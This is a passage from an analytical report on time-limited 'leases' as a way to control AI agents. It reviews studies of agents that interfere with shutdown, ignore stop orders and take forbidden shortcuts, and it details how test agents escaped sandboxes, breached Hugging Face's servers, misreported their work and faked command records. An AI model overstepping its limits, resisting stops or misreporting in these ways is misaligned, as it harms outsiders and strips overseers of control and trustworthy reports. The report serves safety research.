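Some experiments more closely resemble a lease. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on seven office tasks on simulated company computers. In one, the agent has to submit an analysis before the company retires the agent's machine. In another, it has to preserve a half-finished training job before a cost-control system ends it. In a third, a budget shortfall will soon slow a team's cloud services. In all three, the agent can officially request an extension or find an unauthorised shortcut,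 such as interfering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's credits.

The researchers tested ten models on every task under eight sets of conditions, running each combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it.

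Agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers made it impossible to finish by that route. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it less often if it would not help with the task, so both permission and usefulness affected how often they took it.

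A review of the agents' messages and actions supports the same interpretation, confirming in 83 of the 86 cases that the agent had taken a shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules. Most of these agents had at least seen the limit they went on to cross, though they may not have understood it. Some also misdescribed what they had done, for instance by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

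Blocking the official route had an effect that resembles the factory cases, where workers bypassed a guard because they could not otherwise do the job. For a lease, the nearest equivalent is an agent whose extension request goes unanswered because the engineer is away. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers gave agents an approved way to report that they were stuck and counted this as finishing the task. Shortcuts fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. In that small sample, reminding agents of the policy worked just as well, as did stating the specific limit in their instructions. An agent on a lease could have an approved way to hand over unfinished work, so that a lapse does not count as failure.

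The scoring method matters when rates are this low. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which studies models under threats to their survival, used AI judges to label the models' behaviour. Three of its authors checked 50 labels from each of two judges and found the judges 88% and 90% accurate. If 10% of positive labels and 10% of negative labels were wrong, a measured rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of 14%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by checking the state of the simulated computer, for instance whether the credits had moved, but their review still found no unauthorised shortcut in 3 of the 86 cases.

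The comparison with a lease is imperfect because only a machine, a job or a budget was about to expire. The model itself ran on a provider's servers and faced no shutdown. Runs also lasted at most half an hour of working time, so an agent could not prepare for an expiry many hours away.

### Newer models told to stop

The newest large test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). It took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, added a message telling the agent to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The recordings came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (conversations between real developers and coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the message and ten cutoff points per recording, there were 63,000 trials.

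An agent has good reason to doubt an unexpected message telling it to stop, since a stranger might have planted it. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature on the request before responding. With this check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

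The researchers had also run the test without signatures, using 300 trials for each model on each of the first two collections.

| Model | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, signature available | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
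| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Not all the failures in the right-hand column are bad behaviour. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false stop request in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 trials, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. When stop requests were unsigned, the models that stopped most readily for a genuine request were often the easiest to stop with a false one. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a different test, where following an instruction could reduce a model's payoff. About 58% of the models followed the instructions anyway, which made them both stoppable and exploitable, while about 17% were neither.

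On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In one trial, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it, because it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. This was mild resistance, and a short period for saving work would have been enough to avoid it. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, and few of the models that said this had checked the signature.

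One of the six messages, which resembles the end of a lease, told the agent that it had used 95% of its allotted tokens (the units of text by which providers meter a model's use) and must stop immediately. Without signatures, this message had the highest failure rate of the six, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for a message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. One reason may be that a nearly exhausted budget sounds like a deadline. Kimi K3 responded to the warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

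This suggests that agents may work faster, and perhaps less carefully, as a lease runs down. The company could reduce that risk by barring the agent from starting anything hard to reverse in the last few minutes. However, the budget in the experiment never ran out. The message was still an order, and the model could ignore it and keep working.

### Why obeying an order differs from facing a lapse

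In most of these experiments, someone orders or announces a stop, and the researchers record whether the model complies. A lease does not need the model's agreement. In 77% of the failures in *ShutdownMod*'s trials without signatures, the model carried on with its task without registering a refusal. An enforcement point would have stopped all of those agents when the lease ran out. The paper's failure rates therefore overstate how often a lease would fail, provided the lease covers everything the agent is doing.

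The experiments could also understate how much models resist being stopped. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their test. Their models could only propose a next step, which the researchers did not carry out, so no model could prepare in advance or affect whether the request arrived. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes a similar gap in the older work, which focused on sudden crises and did not test preventive action over long periods. Preventive action matters most under a lease, because the agent has regular notice of the next renewal decision.

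Tests that involve time limits mostly do not measure whether agents resist being stopped. *AgentTime* (2026) examines whether agents can estimate how long they have been running and keep to a set duration, but not whether they would try to outlast a limit that someone else enforces. It also cites evidence that models make substantial errors when they predict their own running time. An agent that misjudges the time may still be partway through its work when its lease expires, which could look like a deliberate attempt to make stopping it disruptive.

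A direct test would give an agent a long task, a lease on its machines and accounts, and a renewer who sometimes refuses. The test would run in an isolated network, with the enforcement point outside the agent's control, as it should be in practice. Researchers would need to check for each way the agent might keep going.

| Route | What the test would record |
|---|---|
| Influencing the conditions for renewal | Differences between the agent's summary and an independent log, and unfinished work left at renewal time |
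| Manipulating the renewer | Renewals that a second reviewer with full evidence would have refused |
| Spoofing the renewal signal | Attempted and accepted renewals that the renewer did not send |
| Acting beyond the lease | Any activity by the agent, or by jobs it set up, after the lease has lapsed |

The first row requires a way to distinguish a biased summary from a careless one. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that could help. It gives a model the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement, and checks whether the model recommends keeping the old system only when cast as the old system. For a lease, researchers could have a model summarise the same hour of work twice, once as its own and once as another agent's. If the model left out the failed tests only when its own lease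 was at stake, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

Comparing versions of the test would show why agents interfere. In one version, the engineer refuses to renew the lease and explains why. In another, a message gets lost and the lease lapses by accident. More interference after an accident than after a refusal would fit the off-switch game's prediction. A third version would renew every lease automatically, to show how often agents do the same things for innocent reasons. A fourth would replace the lease with an order to stop, so that researchers could compare the results with those of existing experiments.

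Researchers should count attempts separately from successes. If a test counts only successes, an agent that tries to forge a renewal every hour and always fails would get the same score as an agent that never tries.

Such a test would also have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 600 runs of each version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of interference from a 5% rate, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had 210. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs with no interference. Researchers could save time by using one-minute leases, which would fit thirty renewals into half an hour, but some runs would have to last for days to give an agent time to prepare.

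## Studies of the human who grants renewal

A dangerous agent can keep running even if its lease withstands every technical attack, because the engineer may renew the lease when she should refuse. She may do so because she has stopped reading closely or because the agent has persuaded her. Researchers have studied both problems, but mostly in people who approve an agent's individual actions or discuss politics with a chatbot, not in people who renew leases.

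### Automation bias

People who work with an automated system tend to defer to it and check less themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that it produces. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The engineer would make this error if she renewed the lease because the summary mentioned no problem. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. She would make this error if she renewed the lease because the summary said the tests had passed, even though she had a log of failed tests in front of her.

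Experts make these errors too. Green cites London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number detained. In a more encouraging study, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green still concludes that most of the evidence is against relying on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes.

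Governments still rely on human oversight of their algorithms. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other documents that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a token signature may satisfy them. Fourteen stress that officials may use their own judgement, and ten of these concern risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

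His evidence mostly concerns officials who receive a prediction about one person, and it predates today's agents. But a company could follow his advice by sending its engineers some summaries they should reject and counting how many they catch. Anthropic has commissioned a similar test of people who supervise a coding agent.

### Approval rates for coding agents

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

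An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because 97% of the requests may have been safe. The experiment is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that Anthropic had built to replace manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

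Anthropic published these figures when it made the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not protecting their own code, and may have cared less than an engineer responsible for a company's systems. Anthropic also does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If the timing was not random, some of the apparent decline may come from differences between the testers who reached 50 requests and those who did not.

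Independent evidence is less bleak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US adults who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of the extra actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

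Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The whole study took about 11 minutes, the requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones a careful person might refuse. Approving an extra action was also sometimes reasonable. About 88% of the group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

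For another 44 participants, a model handled routine actions and referred only those that seemed to need a person's decision. It referred all seven extra actions, and the participants approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the first group. Cutting requests from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter, at least in so short a session.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

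The same survey suggests that telling engineers about past incidents will not be enough to make them careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents more may hear about more problems and also approve more actions, but the link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, so they cannot show that awareness makes people careless.

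Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's mistakes. In an experiment with 36 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that an agent had left in its code and that caused no visible failure. Some had evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

An engineer who renews an hourly lease makes at most 24 decisions a day, so she may tire less than someone who answers hundreds of requests. Renewing a lease is also more like approving a plan than approving a single command, and users do push back on plans. However, they may do so because they want something different, without having noticed any danger. A summary of an hour's work leaves out far more than the text of a command does.

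### Persuasion by AI models

An attentive engineer might still sign because the agent gave her convincing reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how persuasive AI models are, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a person who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

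The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did, which was more than any group of people achieved.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
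| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement.

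The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

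In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6p.

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI's persuasion nor the humans' affected a new donation decision. But an engineer decides whether to renew a lease within minutes of reading the summary, so the immediate effect matters more here.

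The experiments did not test a trained renewer who expects manipulation and can refuse without penalty. The participants gave opinions on contested policies or decided whether to donate. They had no duty to check facts and no instruction to refuse when in doubt. The researchers also told the AI models to persuade, which the company would not do with its software agent. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale therefore cannot be converted into a change in the chance that the engineer signs.

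None of these studies combined training, a warning and a free choice to refuse, but some of the results bear on how a renewer with all three might do. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so expertise may help slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect, though knowing that a machine wrote a message is different from expecting deception. In the donation experiment, being free to refuse was not enough to protect participants, who kept whatever they did not give.

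A company could limit how much the agent writes to the engineer and prevent it from chatting with her. A length limit would probably weaken the agent's arguments but not make them harmless, since the AI that wrote at human length and speed still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

### When the agent reports on its own work

An agent that writes the summary can mislead the engineer without arguing for anything. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. In many of these cases, the agent's own checks may have found nothing wrong, but the engineer would still receive a false report. A report can also mislead when everything in it is true. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which facts to disclose.

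Users may not be looking for deception. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which studies agents corrupted by an attacker, argues that people who delegate a task ask "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. An engineer whose only job is to approve or refuse renewals might be more suspicious than someone waiting for the agent to finish a task.

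### A thousand renewals

Even a fairly careful engineer would find it hard to justify her refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she reviews 1,000 renewals of hourly leases, about six weeks' worth, and should refuse five of them. She catches 60% of the bad ones, about the rate at which Yan's first group blocked extra actions, and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. She then refuses three bad renewals and about 20 good ones, so only three of her roughly 23 refusals are right, and two bad renewals get through.

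If the company judged her by the share of decisions she got right, she would score 97.8%, while a colleague who approved everything without reading it would score 99.5%.

If she spends five minutes reading each summary, a thousand take her 83 hours. The 20 needless stops, at twenty minutes each, add nearly seven more. The company therefore spends about 90 hours to stop three bad renewals, or 30 hours for each one. This is worthwhile only if the average bad renewal would do more harm than losing 30 hours of work. Deleting a customer database could easily do that much harm, but a company that has not yet had a disaster will notice only the 90 hours. Each needless stop also brings an immediate complaint, while a mistaken renewal may cause no visible harm for months.

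The company and its engineer therefore both have reasons to approve everything or to automate the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they also warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 reports the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effects clear.

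Automation may improve review when the danger is an ordinary mistake. A reviewer that caught 89% of bad renewals, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, would stop four or five of the five. But an adaptive system could look for the cases the reviewer misses and use them repeatedly. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to find such cases in Anthropic's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

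An AI reviewer can also be vulnerable to false claims. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to deceive another into giving approval. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of conversations that contained a false claim and in 27% of those that did not. The researchers did not randomly assign the false claims in this comparison, so other differences between the conversations could explain part of the gap.

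### Two-person approval

The company could require two engineers to sign each renewal, so that either can stop the agent by refusing. If both have the error rates in the example and make their mistakes independently, together they catch 84% of the bad renewals but also refuse nearly twice as many good ones as one engineer would. Requiring both to refuse before the agent stops would avoid most of the needless stops, but it would catch fewer bad renewals than one engineer would.

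| Arrangement | Bad renewals stopped, out of 5 | Good renewals refused, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 3 | 20 |
| Two engineers, either can refuse | 4.2 | 39 |
| Two engineers, both must refuse | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Adding a second engineer helps only if that engineer catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught six. Commands that the classifier missed were therefore more likely than average to get past the testers too, even though the testers were people and the classifier was a program. Two engineers who read the same misleading summary would probably share even more of their mistakes.

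There is little direct evidence about two-person approval of AI agents. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, but the survey did not measure whether the extra review caught more problems. The guard on the Waterfall train was a second person who could stop it, but he did not use his brake. A second engineer with her own evidence would add more if she also decided before learning the first engineer's decision.

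### Independent evidence

The case for basing renewal on evidence the agent did not write is stronger, though mostly indirect. People in the persuasion experiments could not tell which claims were false, and developers often receive false reports of finished work. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what an agent had changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review. These included reading secrets and running destructive commands. More careful developers may simply inspect more diffs, so this does not prove that inspecting diffs made them careful. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

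More evidence helps only if it would look different when something is wrong. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defects. If the engineer relies on the gateway's traffic log, for example, she needs to know what normal traffic looks like, and someone has to update that baseline as the agent's work changes.

### Refusal as the default

Making a lease deny by default does not stop the engineer from signing renewals out of habit. In manual mode, Claude Code also waits for the user's approval before acting, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

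A stricter default would refuse some actions without asking the user. In Yan's third group, 35 participants set a rule of "always", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the extra actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules and "ask" for 114. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the extra actions, a higher rate than in the other two groups. The rates are not directly comparable, because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules had sent to them. Still, the group blocked less overall than the participants who decided on every action.

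For the software agent, a "never" rule might make the lease lapse whenever the gateway log shows a connection to an unknown machine, whatever the engineer thinks of the agent's explanation. The agent could not keep the lease by persuading her, because she would no longer make that decision. Such a rule would also cause more needless stops.

The company can measure how well its engineers review by planting summaries that they should refuse, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands. Refusing a planted summary wouldn't have to stop the agent, and the engineer would learn immediately whether she had been right. She seldom finds that out after a real renewal. About 90 planted summaries, or three months at one a day, would be enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within ten percentage points.

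## Agents that acted outside their permitted limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this incident affected a real company's machines. The records are detailed enough to show which limits the agents got past and which held.

### A test that reached another company

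The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives software with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

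The agents used the shared service to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. The AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from the safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials left exposed online, ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied private code and data.

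About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the board, and their failures were not independent. One agent started the main board and others came across its messages. Of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The agents were mostly copies of one model using one service, so a single discovery could spread to all of them, much as one software bug can disable two identical enforcement points.

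### Why the agents kept going

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they had read in the test's published paper that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and judged this the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, the motive that OpenAI's technical report emphasises. But OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they could already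 calculate.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes. Similarly, some workers in the factory study bypassed a guard because they could not do the job otherwise. An agent that could report a task as impossible without losing marks would have had less reason to cheat.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using the stolen credentials.

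METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Its findings do not suggest that the agents were mainly trying to keep themselves running. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. Stopping an individual agent therefore did not stop the project. If each agent had its own lease, every lease could expire on time while the work continued under newer ones, so a company would need to be able to refuse renewal to the whole group.

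The incident also shows less about ordinary use because these safeguards were missing. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the main board.

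### How people detected and stopped the agents

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

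Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were.

On 27 June and 7 July, people with the authority to stop the tests let the work continue despite evidence that agents had exceeded their limits. Both decisions were, in effect, renewals. With a one-hour lease, 281 renewals would have come due between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the time OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July. Someone might have refused one, but staff who looked at the same evidence in the same way could have approved them all.

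A rule that ended the lease after any unapproved internet connection would have depended less on their judgement. Enforcing it would still have required a way to distinguish the agents' traffic from ordinary package downloads, because both used the same service.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. OpenAI acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems when the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July, after an alert about strange activity in its systems.

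That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
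| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if staff do not respond.

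The automatic stop is a dead-man mechanism, but it starts counting only after an alert. Stopping the agents an hour after the alert on 19 July would have prevented all three actions in the table. A mechanism that trips only when staff fail to answer would not have tripped on 27 June, because staff did answer. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

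### Escaping a network limit and escaping a computing lease

Internet access let the agents act on other companies' machines but not run on them. An agent needs a trained model, hardware to run it, and a place to carry out the model's commands. In July, the commands reached Hugging Face's servers, but the available evidence indicates that the models producing them were still running on OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

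Part of that evidence comes from 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC. They included all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Their access to another company's servers did not keep them running. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, although Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day. METR thinks something external probably stopped the agents on 12 July, but it does not know what, and it did not examine the ends of their transcripts.

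The way OpenAI ended the incident supports the same conclusion. It stopped the test runs, then all training and use of the main model. It reports no activity by a copy of the model outside the company, but does not say whether it ruled out theft of the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model and are needed to run a copy. On the published evidence, a lease on computing would still have applied to the agents after the network limits had failed.

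| Limit | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| No internet access | Failed |
| No contact between agents | Failed |
| Restricted access to the shared service | Failed |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Failed, until the company locked the agents out |
| Accurate record of the agents' commands | Failed in places |
| OpenAI's ability to stop the runs | Held |
| Model running only on OpenAI's computing | No reported failure |

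The agents came closer to threatening the last two limits on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines that supported their sandboxes. Responders later shut down six containers that the models had created for themselves and removed 22 administrator accounts. If the enforcement point for a computing lease had been in that cluster, the agents might have been able to change it. To prevent this, its program and keys would have had to be kept somewhere the agents could not access.

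False records of commands also matter to anyone who has to approve a renewal. In about 7% of the transcripts METR analysed, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. The examples METR found were small tests in which the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the false outputs were still in the transcripts METR read. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records, so a company would need to know which record its renewer reads.

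METR's own figures are somewhat uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of them. They found several errors in its work and say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

### What continued after an agent stopped

Some agents left scripts in their sandboxes that sent information to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped. One script revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. The scripts were still on OpenAI's machines, so a lease could have ended them, but only if it covered the sandboxes as well as the model.

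An agent placed a script on Hugging Face's servers, where it checked for new commands every five seconds. The expiry of a lease at OpenAI would not have stopped the script, and Hugging Face had to remove it. The script would have received no new commands once no agent was running, but a script with a complete set of instructions could have continued without an agent.

Later agents could also use what earlier ones had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. Rebuilding the service in early July had not removed all the effects of that activity, because OpenAI had trained the main model while an earlier message board was in use. Agents using that model set up a new board within about two days of the rebuild.

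OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down. They then found another version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A lease could have helped, because a forgotten version would have stopped when nobody renewed it. It would not help if a program automatically renewed every lease still in use.

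### Other incidents

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The July incident was therefore not isolated, but the rate of such incidents is unknown because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks in which agents stayed within their limits, and many incidents may have gone unnoticed.

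The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a count that does include uneventful runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of its cybersecurity tests. In one case, an agent went beyond its task and pressured a software maintainer outside the test, but it needed the maintainer's cooperation and the maintainer refused. The 8% applies to those tests and should not be used as a rate for office work.

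Some of the other cases resulted from misconfiguration. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations. The breaches show that agents may harm outsiders when a boundary is missing or misplaced, but they are weaker evidence about whether an agent could defeat a working boundary.

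In another failure at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, so once again the company could still cut off the agent's computing after a network limit failed. It also announced a pause in other work that gave its most capable models access to tools.

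These cases only partly match the pattern in Perez's data, where missed stops coincided with a lack of legal authority or technical capacity. OpenAI had both on 27 June, but its staff let the run continue. A company can therefore have a working stop and someone entitled to use it, yet fail to act because that person misjudges the evidence.

### Running on someone else's machines

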